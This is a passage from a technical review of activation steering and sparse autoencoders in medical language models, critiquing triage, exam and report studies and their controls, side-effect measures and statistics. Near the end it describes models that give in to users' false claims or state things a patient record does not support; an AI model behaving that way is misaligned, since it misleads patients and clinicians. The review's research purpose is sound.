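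The SAE's own errors make this hard to believe. The researchers trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token. An SAE this crude would reproduce activations imperfectly, so passing the model's activations through it should alter some wording and change a few borderline decisions, whichever features the experimenter clamps. For comparison, 14 decisions changed in the run with a random direction at strength 1, though some of those changes probably came from the decoding.

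An edit that never took effect would produce exactly this result if the decoding was otherwise the same. Such a bug is easy to make, since code can compute a new activation and fail to pass it on. A bug is the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain. The clamped values may have been close to those the features already had, and small edits can take effect and still change few answers. Those made by Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed at most two of 60. Comparing the steered and unsteered answers word for word would largely settle the question. If even the wording never changed, the edit almost certainly did not reach the later layers.

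### The knowledge-action gap

The paper's headline result is a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points, which is the hazard probe's AUC of 98.2% minus Qwen's sensitivity of 45.1%. AUC (AUROC in the paper) measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases, whereas sensitivity depends on the threshold for flagging a case. A model that ranked every case perfectly but flagged only the most alarming 45% of hazards would have a gap of 55 points, while a coin toss would have no gap because its AUC and sensitivity are both 50%.

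The gap between the probe and Qwen's answers is smaller when both are scored on the same measure, but it remains. The best probe classified 96.25% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's answers were right in 70.25%. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 89.6%, at least 44 points above Qwen's under the original scoring rule and at least 16 points above it under the refined one.

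However, the way the dataset was built made the probe's task easier. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were vignettes, and of the 256 harmless cases, 188 were real messages. A rule that labeled every vignette a hazard and every real message harmless, regardless of medical content, would be right about 91.7% of the hazards and 73.4% of the harmless cases. For a yes-or-no rule, AUC is the average of these two figures, so the rule would score 0.83. It would also get 80% of all cases right, more than Qwen did.

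The source of the text can't explain the whole result, though. There are 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case, and an AUC of 0.982 means that the probe put about 680 of these pairs in the wrong order. In 8,976 pairs, both cases are vignettes. If all the wrong pairs were among these, the probe would still have ordered 92% of them correctly. (This treats the published AUC as if it came from a single ranking of all 400 cases.)

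A better reason to doubt that the probe measures the model's knowledge is that it worked almost as well at layer 0, the first layer tested, where its AUC was already 0.96. Activations there contain little more than the words themselves, so much of the probe's success may come from words such as "overdose". The probe had also learned from hundreds of labelled examples what these physicians counted as a hazard, whereas Qwen had only a short prompt. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on word counts would show how much the model's own processing adds, but Basu and colleagues report no such comparison.

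The researchers steered along the difference between caught and missed hazards, not along the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. The two directions are about 60 degrees apart, so the trial leaves open whether the information the probe detected could have changed the decisions.

### Later evidence on reading and steering

Fraile Navarro and colleagues repeat the 53-point figure in their study of answer formats. Several newer papers that use other tasks all find that a direction can be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it.

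Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions for each concept, ranging from one suited to probing to the difference between two group averages. They compared how well the directions steered when each disturbed unrelated text equally. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was.

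This is because a good probe gives little weight to anything that varies widely among cases of the same kind, since such variation makes the two groups harder to tell apart. If the groups also differ a lot in those respects, an edit along the probe's direction mostly leaves that difference out and moves the activation somewhere neither group occupies.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a more extreme split between detection and steering. One direction distinguished invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it hardly changed the model's behaviour and tended to make fabrication worse. The direction that did steer the model, one for refusing to answer, was a weak detector.

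Liu cites the triage trial and reports a similar failure on medical exam questions. Most of the work used a Llama model, but Liu also tested nine settings on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, where accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. Liu used the same code to steer along a refusal direction and saw the expected effect, so a bug is a less likely explanation for this failure than for the SAE result in the triage trial.

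Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions. When a model's wrong answers varied from run to run, steering made an "I don't know" response 18 to 44 percentage points more likely. When the model kept giving the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model could reach one on another attempt. It may be easier to steer a triage model to respond "I'm not sure, ask a nurse" than to steer it to the right answer.

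### When to report logit differences

A flip count treats an edit that almost changes a decision the same as one that has no effect. If the model gives its decision as a single token, the experimenter can measure the shift directly using logits, the scores a model gives tokens before it converts them into probabilities. For triage, the useful measure is again $M$, here the logit of "urgent" minus the logit of "routine". The effect of the edit on a case is $M$ with steering minus $M$ without it. If these are the only two options, the probability of "urgent" is $1/(1+e^{-M})$. Suppose an edit raises $M$ from −4 to −2. The probability of "urgent" rises from 2% to 12%, but greedy decoding still gives "routine", so the change does not add to the flip count.

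Logit differences are most useful when few cases lie near the point where the decision flips, when the experimenter is comparing steering strengths, or when the flip count is zero. They involve no random sampling, so even a small trial can detect a small effect. If Basu and colleagues had measured them in the SAE runs, values unchanged to the last decimal would have suggested that the edit never took effect, while small changes would have suggested that it was too weak.

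Changes in $M$ can't replace flips in a claim about decisions. An edit can raise the average $M$ by making obvious emergencies look more urgent, without helping any patient. The average also doesn't show which cases move the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, such cases made up between 3% and 50% of each of the 36 sets of questions. A paper should therefore report the average and spread of the changes, along with the flips in each direction.

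In a free-text answer, no single token contains the decision. An experimenter can let the model finish its answer, then ask for a one-word verdict and measure $M$ at that point. This measures a decision given in a new format, and that decision may differ from the advice in the text.

### Recovering the trade-off behind the decisions

A model's sensitivity can rise because it recognises hazards better or because it raises the alarm more readily. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, which steers models by prompt, offers a way to distinguish these two causes using only the models' answers.

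The researchers first asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions. In a separate query, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department. They then fitted a logistic curve to the decisions. In its simplest form, with $p$ as the stated probability, the curve is

$$P(\text{send}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bp)}}$$

The model is equally likely to send the patient or not at the threshold $t = -a/b$. Solving the earlier threshold formula, $t = 1/(1+R)$, for $R$ gives the implied cost ratio:

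$$R = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

For example, if $a = -2$ and $b = 10$, the threshold is 20% and the model behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a false alarm. If steering changes $a$ to −1, the threshold drops to 10% and the model behaves as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad. $b$ measures how closely the decisions follow the model's own probabilities, so an edit that lowers $b$ makes the decisions more erratic. In the study, a single threshold generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

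The study suggests another explanation for results like Qwen's. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of clear emergencies and raised false alarms in about 10% of other cases. The researchers couldn't query that product, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities ranked the cases with an AUC of at least 0.95. Subtracting the 48% detection rate from that AUC, as in the triage trial, would give a knowledge-action gap of about 47 points.

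Yet much of the gap closed when the researchers added a sentence to GPT-5-mini's prompt saying that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm. The share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. A difference in threshold does not explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody has prompted Qwen for its probabilities on the 400 triage cases, so it is unknown how much of its gap is due to caution.

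An implied ratio is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it, and most of the models in the study stated poorly calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model sends patients whenever it puts the risk at 20% or more, but half of the patients it puts at 20% turn out to have an emergency. The model's stated probabilities imply a ratio of four, but the outcomes imply a ratio of one. A hospital should care about the ratio based on outcomes, and calculating it requires cases with known answers.

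Steering with an emergency direction might raise the probability a model states as well as its readiness to send the patient to hospital, a problem that prompting about costs mostly avoids. If both rise together, the implied ratio stays the same even though many more patients go to hospital. The experimenter should therefore ask for probabilities with and without steering, and calculate the steered model's ratio from each set. The ratio from the unsteered probabilities shows the total change in the model's caution, and the ratio from the steered ones shows how much of that change remains after accounting for the change in stated risk.

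## Control conditions, simpler alternatives and side effects

If a triage model catches more hazards with an edit, the edited concept may not be the reason. Any disturbance of the same size, or an edit to an unrelated feature, might have had the same effect. Even if the concept is the reason, adding a sentence to the prompt might have helped more. Each of these three possibilities needs its own comparison.

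| Compare the steered model with | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The unsteered model, run twice | Ordinary variation between runs | Any disturbance would do the same |
| A random edit of the same size | A general disturbance | Many meaningful features would do the same |
| An edit to an unrelated but meaningful feature | An effect that many features share | A written instruction would do as well |
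| A good prompt | A benefit available without access to the model's internals | Training on the same examples would do better |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples | A benefit available from ordinary training | The edit does harm elsewhere |

Comparisons with random and unrelated edits test whether the concept explains the change. Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning test whether steering is worth using.

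### Matching the size of a random edit

To make a random control for an edit that adds a direction, the experimenter draws one random number for each number in the activation, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and adds it at the same layer and tokens and with the same strength as the real direction. For clamping, the experimenter measures how far the real edit moved each activation, then moves that activation the same distance in a random direction.

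Ablation needs more care, because a random direction captures very little of an activation. In $d$ dimensions, the typical component of $h$ along a random direction is

$$|h \cdot u| \approx \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Qwen's activations have 3,584 numbers, so ablating a random direction typically removes a component only 1.7% as long as the activation and will nearly always look harmless. A fairer control moves the activation along the random direction by the same distance as the real ablation moved it.

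Edits of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) finds that how strongly behaviour responds to a small change in a steering vector depends on the direction of that change. Adding a vector also changes both the length and the angle of an activation, so *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering methods at matched angles. Experimenters can add a second control that matches the disturbance instead of the length, by strengthening the random edit until it changes next-token probabilities on ordinary text as much as the real edit does.

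The control condition must also exclude the concept being steered. More than a fifth of the features in the triage trial's SAE were associated with hazards, so a random draw of 20 features would include four or five hazard features on average unless the experimenter excluded them. A control that keeps part of the concept can still steer a model. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane. When the researchers built that plane from one real direction and one random one, steering got worse in most models but still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

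### How many random draws

A single random direction may help or hurt by luck, so the experimenter needs enough of them to see how much the results vary. If $k$ of $N$ random edits do at least as well as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + N}$$

With three random edits, $p$ cannot fall below 0.25, even if the real edit beats them all. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random edits, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99. The triage trial used one random direction as the control for its best method.

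The experimenter should also tune the random edits with the same search as the real one. If the real direction was run at the best of 140 combinations of layer and strength, each random direction should also be run at its own best of the 140. If that takes too much computation, the experimenter can choose the settings on development cases and run all the random edits only on the test cases, but the comparison then favours the real edit because the random ones have had less tuning.

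### Unrelated but meaningful features

Random directions are a weak control for steering. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or disclosing uncertainty. Another model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. Steering towards a behaviour had a statistically significant effect on 33% to 50% of the other behaviours, depending on the model, and the median of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

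The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the larger one excludes pairs with no significant effect. Still, a meaningful direction often changes unrelated behaviours, while a random one hardly changes them. An emergency direction that beats 99 random directions may therefore have no special connection with emergencies.

*Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) tested 29 SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, whereas a feature about immigration changed it by 3.9 points.

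For an emergency feature, suitable controls might include features for legal language, for sadness, and for alarm in non-medical texts. These controls should be about as active on the patients' messages as the emergency feature, and the experimenter should edit them by the same amount. If the alarm feature corrects as many missed hazards as the emergency feature, the result is evidence about alarm in general, not about medical emergencies.

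### A good prompt and fine-tuning

For a fair comparison, researchers should tune the prompt on the same development cases as the edit and make a similar number of attempts. "You are a careful doctor" is too weak a baseline, since one sentence about the consequences of missed emergencies helped GPT-5-mini a lot.

Whether steering can match prompting depends on the target. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at making a model imitate public figures, which requires knowledge. Steered text also scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted text. Expert decisions depend on knowledge too, so steering may also do poorly on them. But prompting can fail as well. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias were unreliable in hiring.

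Prompts are easy to write, so a hospital would normally use one whether or not it also steered the model. The most useful comparison is therefore often between a good prompt alone and the same prompt with steering.

Fine-tuning should use the same labelled cases that produced the steering direction. A common method that takes fairly little compute is LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If LoRA corrects more errors than steering and causes fewer new ones, steering has little advantage except that it is easy to switch off.

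If a probe can detect hazards in the model's activations, an even simpler alternative is for the clinic to use it as an alarm and send the flagged messages to a nurse. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, so it avoids the side effects of steering. A trial whose only purpose is to catch more hazards should compare steering with this alarm.

### Do sparse autoencoders steer better than simple methods?

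AxBench, the 2025 benchmark behind much of this dispute, tests whether a method can bring a concept into a model's answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{fluency}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{concept}}}$$

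A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with SAE features scored below 0.2, lower than simple baselines, and prompting scored highest by a wide margin.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench used poorly labelled features and the same steering strength for every feature. They found new labels using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each forum, they matched features to tags, dropped features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They tested each feature on 20 instructions at strengths from 100 to 575. They used some of the answers to choose each feature's strength and the rest to score the feature at that strength.

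With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about as well as AxBench's published result for LoRA, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered features that their method had selected, but kept the old labels. These features did better than randomly chosen ones, so some of the gain comes from choosing better features.

Easier concepts may also explain part of the SAE's score relative to LoRA's. LoRA was scored on AxBench's own list of concepts, whereas the new tests used mostly familiar topics, on which prompting also scored higher than it did on AxBench's list. A direct test would run LoRA and the SAE on the same concepts. The SAE method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

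SAE steering trailed prompting by much less on the concept rating alone, because it lost most of its points on fluency and on following instructions. When the researchers turned up a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in production.

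The automated judge made mistakes. When the model was steered with a "cavalry" feature and asked about a chicken, it wrote about a hungry horse, and the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen ran a small trial in which Danish bachelor's students rated answers. The students tended to give some higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method. With so few raters, the trial could easily have missed a moderate bias.

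Google DeepMind's negative results from 2025 are often cited in this dispute, although they concern detection rather than steering. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on new kinds of disguised requests. Ordinary probes on the activations remained almost perfect, while probes that used only a few SAE features got worse. The team had expected the SAE probes to handle the change better because they would have less room to learn irrelevant patterns. It then gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result along with failures elsewhere, including AxBench.

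In a discussion of the post, Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not have won this comparison. Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features. That is closer to what a doctor does when choosing a feature to steer.

SAEs helped the DeepMind team discover that its harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, achieved similar results on this kind of task without SAEs. Their informal summary, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes promising results that disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong baseline.

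Both sides now agree that prompting beats SAE steering on AxBench, and that careful selection makes SAE features steer better. How SAEs compare with other ways of editing activations depends on the model, the concept and the feature. One reason may be that SAEs miss many concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in an artificial test with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

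The AxBench results don't show which steering method is best for expert decisions, because the benchmark rewards answers that bring up a chosen topic. In one test, a model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2, although the warning would be a side effect in a decision task.

### Looking for side effects

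Steering can have side effects on the model's general ability, unrelated decisions, the quality of its text and how it treats different groups of people. A trial needs a test for each, because good results on one don't predict good results on another.

**General ability.** Anthropic steered its 29 features at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Not every edit has such a safe range. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), steering Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests also lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning, even though the model refused none of the benchmark questions.

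A test can also be too small to detect a loss in accuracy. Suppose an edit changes 60 answers on a 1,000-question exam, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The net change is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 percentage points. If the exam has only 100 questions and six answers change, three in each direction, the interval is about ±4.8 points. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

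Exams miss many of steering's side effects on unrelated decisions. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods in three models on 18 datasets. Reasoning scores barely changed, while answers about morality and politics changed much more, as did social behaviours such as flattering the user. The reasoning scores were stable partly because the standard setup discarded edits that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

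Siu and colleagues summarise side effects with a root mean square:

$$\text{side effects} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\text{steered score}_k - \text{unsteered score}_k)^2}$$

If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, their average change is zero, but this measure gives 10. The difference matters because side effects often go in both directions. For example, steering to reduce hallucination shifted political answers to the left in Gemma 2 2B and to the right in Llama 3.1 8B.

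If a clinic's message-sorting model also does other jobs, such as drafting letters or answering questions about appointments, the trial should include those tasks. If only some inputs need the edit, the software can apply it to those alone. Siu and colleagues found that this usually reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions resembled ordinary prompts and the software applied the edit too often.

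**Text quality.** *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a strongly steered response that passed an automatic check even though its meaning was distorted. Someone should therefore read a random sample of steered answers, including those the software scored as correct.

A steering edit can help one group of people and harm another. In Anthropic's study, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Siu and colleagues also found that steering that reduced Qwen 2.5 7B's stereotyped answers to questions about people could make the model more willing to agree with openly toxic statements.

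The same problem can affect triage. Suppose a model misses 80 hazards, 50 in messages from native English speakers and 30 in messages from other patients, and an edit corrects 18 in the first group and 2 in the second. The overall correction rate is 25%, but the rates for the two groups are 36% and 7%. Experimenters should report corrections and disruptions separately for groups such as older patients, women and people writing in a second language. They have to plan for this when collecting cases, because each group must include enough hazards.

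Anthropic found that steering a model by turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered its bias scores on all nine dimensions tested and left its accuracy on the bias questions about the same. The study used multiple-choice questions and sampled only ten answers per question, so it could not reliably detect small effects. In preliminary tests on abortion and immigration questions, prompting had intended and unintended effects comparable to those of steering.

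### Forecasting side effects

Nobody can test every behaviour, so researchers have begun to predict which ones an edit will change. A common shortcut is to measure the angle between two steering directions and assume that similar directions have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that this angle explains at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

The angle between two steering directions cannot fully predict their side effects, because the angle is the same in either order but the effect of each behaviour on the other may differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

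Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary answers from the unsteered model. From these they learn a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the edited layer. They also train a probe $r_j$ at the later layer for each behaviour $j$. The forecast for steering along direction $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

$W v_i$ estimates what the edit will look like when it reaches the later layer, and the dot product measures how much of behaviour $j$ it will contain there. A positive dot product means the behaviour should become stronger. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

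The method is worse at forecasting the size of an effect. Some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, and knowing which ones predicts the largest effects better than the forecast does. The underlying ratings are also uncertain, because they came from a language model and blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours. A clinic could use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but a forecast of no harm wouldn't justify skipping a test.

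Steering tended to make the models either more elaborate, with longer explanations and more initiative, or more terse, and this pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. The change in length is a particular risk in free-text triage, where a longer answer has more chances to mention a doctor or an ambulance. The experimenter should compare the length of steered and unsteered answers.

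In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict which SAE features would steer cleanly, using statistics that take little compute, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features. The study covered 300 features in each of four models. It measured how cleanly a feature steered by how consistently it changed the model's output scores across different texts, and by how many features at a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output.

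In Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to be clean disturbed about 26% fewer later features, relative to their effect, than features predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more consistent. In GPT-2, an old and very small model, the clean features did better on both measures. In Gemma 2 2B, their only benefit was a 4% reduction in disturbance. The most useful statistic also differed between models. Duan measured changes inside the model rather than harmful behaviour, so a feature that looks clean by this standard still needs the tests above.

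### New wordings, formats and sites

An edit may work only on cases that resemble those used to develop it. To find out, the experimenter fixes the feature, layer, tokens and strength, then runs these tests without further tuning:

- **New wordings.** Rewrite each case in several ways, have an expert check that the right decision is unchanged, and count how often the steered decision stays the same across versions. The unsteered model needs the same test, since it may be inconsistent too.
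- **New formats.** Run the cases with lettered options in different orders and with free-text answers.
- **New sites.** Hold back all cases from at least one hospital or employer. Messages from a different clinic may vary in language, typical illnesses and the share of hazards.

Researchers should report results separately for each wording, format and site, because pooling them can hide a failure at a small clinic if the edit succeeds at a large one. They should also report whether the edit needs a different strength at each site, since each clinic would then need labelled cases to set the strength.

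*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites work from 2024 in which steering often transferred poorly when the prompts changed. The thesis compares seven ways of writing the prompts used to create a steering direction, on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The resulting directions differed, but none was clearly best overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others, so rewriting the training prompts is unlikely to help with a concept that steers badly.

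In the thesis, steering was more reliable when the two groups of training examples were well separated along the steering direction. The experimenter can easily check this before steering. If the activations of emergencies and routine messages overlap a lot along the emergency direction, the results are likely to be uneven.

Steering results may not transfer from one model to another. Siu and colleagues found that the ranking of steering methods was fairly stable across three sizes of Qwen 2.5, but not across Qwen, Llama and Gemma. A hospital that replaces its model has to find the steering direction again and repeat the trial.

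### An average effect and an effect on most cases

Ten patients have hazards that a triage model misses. In each case, the score for "urgent" is 2 points below the score for "routine". Two edits change this gap as follows:

| | Change in the score for "urgent" relative to "routine" | Average change | Hazards now caught | Cases moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | +1.7 in all ten cases | +1.7 | 0 | 0 |
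| Edit B | +8 in three cases, −1 in seven | +1.7 | 3 | 7 |

Both edits have the same average effect, but they affect individual cases differently. Edit A moves all ten cases in the right direction without changing any decision, and a slightly higher strength would correct all ten. Edit B corrects three decisions and makes the model more confident in seven wrong ones. If the effect grows in proportion to strength, increasing the strength of Edit B will never correct the decisions for those seven patients.

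Someone who counts only corrected decisions would prefer Edit B and miss the other seven cases. Reporting the share of cases that moved in the intended direction would reveal them.

The experimenter can also check what the three corrected cases have in common. If all three patients mentioned chest pain, Edit B may work only for chest pain. The experimenter can then test that narrower claim on new patients, half with chest pain and half with other hazards.

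## Steering medical question answering and report writing

Exams and X-ray reports are easier to score than free-text triage, because an exam has an answer key and an X-ray comes with a radiologist's original report. Four 2026 trials of steering on such tasks reported gains, but in each the score could also have risen for reasons that would not help a patient.

### A small gain on medical exams

Liu and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They trained an SAE on its activations at layer 19 and ranked the features by ReasonScore, which is high for features that are most active near words typical of reasoning and lower for those that respond to only a few of those words. They took the 100 top-ranked features and steered by raising feature values, at strengths of 2 and 4.

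They tested the model on MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) and PubMedQA.

| | Accuracy, unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Reasoning tokens, unsteered | Strength 2 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 56.8% | 59.7% | 58.9% | 1,682 | 1,886 | 2,912 |
| MedMCQA | 50.5% | 52.2% | 52.5% | 1,287 | 1,500 | 2,457 |
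| PubMedQA | 70.8% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 670 | 861 | 2,187 |

The gains were statistically significant on MedQA (p = 0.002) and PubMedQA (p < 0.001), but not on MedMCQA (p = 0.15). Liu and colleagues had reported significant gains on all three in the abstract they submitted in December 2025. Steering did not make the reasoning more factual. Hallucinated claims per answer rose from 2.20 to 2.38 on MedMCQA at strength 2 and did not change significantly on the other two benchmarks.

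### Where the gain could come from

Liu and colleagues ranked features by the model's accuracy on the test questions after steering. The "top-performing features" they describe steering could be those with the highest ReasonScore or those that did best on the test. If they are the latter, some of the gain is luck. Even if none of the 100 features had any effect, the best five would average about 1.8 points above the baseline if accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Accuracy would vary that much if two runs differed in correctness on about one question in five. Choosing the features on MedQA's training questions would have avoided this problem.

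The rankings contain some information. MedQA and MedMCQA shared 13 of their top 20 features at strength 4, whereas two random rankings of 100 features would share about four. But this overlap could occur even if no feature helped. If many features damage the model on both exams, the harmless ones will fill the top of both lists.

The reported confidence intervals are too narrow for 1,273 questions. With one answer per question, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 56.8% should be about

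$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.568 \times 0.432}{1273}} \approx \pm 2.7 \text{ points}$$

The paper gives intervals of 56.5% to 57.0% for the unsteered model and 58.4% to 61.0% for the steered one. By the same formula, the first would need more than 100,000 answers and the second about 5,500. The paper's comparison of reasoning lengths also suggests repeated answers. It uses a test that ranks the paired differences and adds up ranks. With 1,273 pairs, all the ranks add up to 810,901, but the paper reports a sum of 6,010,329, which would need at least 3,467 pairs.

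The table therefore probably pools runs with several different features, each compared with its own baseline run. Repeated answers to the same question reduce the noise from individual runs, but they cannot replace new questions. If the significance tests treated the pooled answers as independent, their p-values are too small. The wider interval would not by itself rule out a gain, because the steered and unsteered models answered the same questions. Judging the gain requires the number of corrections and disruptions among the 1,273 questions.

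Liu and colleagues ran no controls with random features or longer reasoning, and they leave both comparisons to future work. They argue that length does not explain the gain, because strength 4 produced much longer reasoning than strength 2 without better accuracy, and because longer answers within each condition were no more accurate. The second argument is weak because models tend to write more about hard questions and also get more of them wrong, which could hide a benefit from thinking longer. The first is better, but a little extra reasoning could still help even if a lot does not. Prompting the unsteered model to write roughly 200 more tokens on MedQA would test this directly.

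The features may also respond to the vocabulary of reasoning more than to reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the same model and layer with a different SAE and a different way of selecting features. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. This noticeably activated 59 or 77 of the 100 candidate features, depending on which reasoning texts had been used to select them. For the remaining features, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as paraphrased reasoning that no longer activated the feature. Across all the models they studied, none of the 248 features tested with counterexamples met their strict definition of a reasoning feature.

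When Ma and colleagues amplified three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, scores on two hard maths and science tests stayed the same or fell. This test matters because a feature for words like "wait" could still be useful if amplifying it made the model recheck its work.

Liu, working separately from Liu and colleagues, did include a random control, and found no reliable gain from steering a related Llama model on the same questions. Erasing a direction associated with failed reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore overlapped with something the model needed, even though steering along it did not help. A much simpler method, having the model answer each question ten times and taking the most common answer, raised accuracy by 7.4 points. This was more than twice the gain from steering the reasoning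 features, but it took about ten times as much computation.

Liu and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept that changing these features can shift overall accuracy. Their error types came from the answers of OpenAI's o1 rather than the steered model, so to show that a group of features corrects the type of error it resembles, they would want to steer single features or groups on a larger set of the steered model's own errors.

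### What the MedQA audit found

The same study found flaws in 26 of the 63 questions on which o1's answer was marked wrong. In one, a three-month-old baby has a heart murmur and tires easily, and the official answer is a missing piece of chromosome 22. The question bank has since added that the baby's muscles cramp when someone takes her blood pressure. Cramping like this is a sign of the chromosome disorder. Without that detail, exposure to alcohol in the womb was also a plausible answer. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini flagged any of the 26 questions as flawed. GPT-5.2, a later model, flagged six.

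Leaving out the flawed questions raises o1's accuracy from 95.1% to 97.0%. More questions are probably flawed, because Liu and colleagues checked only those that o1 got wrong. A model can match the answer key on a flawed question by guessing or by having seen the question in training.

Flaws like these matter most for strong models. The flawed questions made up 41% of o1's apparent errors, but could account for at most 5% of the roughly 550 errors made by the unsteered 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers kept all 26 flawed questions in the steering test because, they argued, the flaws affect every condition equally. This is probably roughly true, but steering added only about 37 correct answers overall, so rescoring without the 26 would be worthwhile.

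### Standing firm against a user who is wrong

Patients and doctors also dispute a model's answers. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stick to a patient's record. They aimed to reduce sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false claim, and hallucination, where it states something the record does not support.

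For each behaviour, they wrote 200 pairs of answers to the same question, one faithful to the record and one not. They used the pairs to find attention heads that distinguished faithful from unfaithful answers, and kept only heads whose removal affected the behaviour. They then edited each head's output $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, \rho(t)\, \sigma\, v$$

Here $v$ is the direction from unfaithful to faithful answers, $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The factor $\rho(t)$ makes the edit fade after the first few tokens. A detector sets the gate $s$ between 0 and 1 based on the user's latest message, so the edit should be close to zero unless the user makes a false claim or presses the model to agree.

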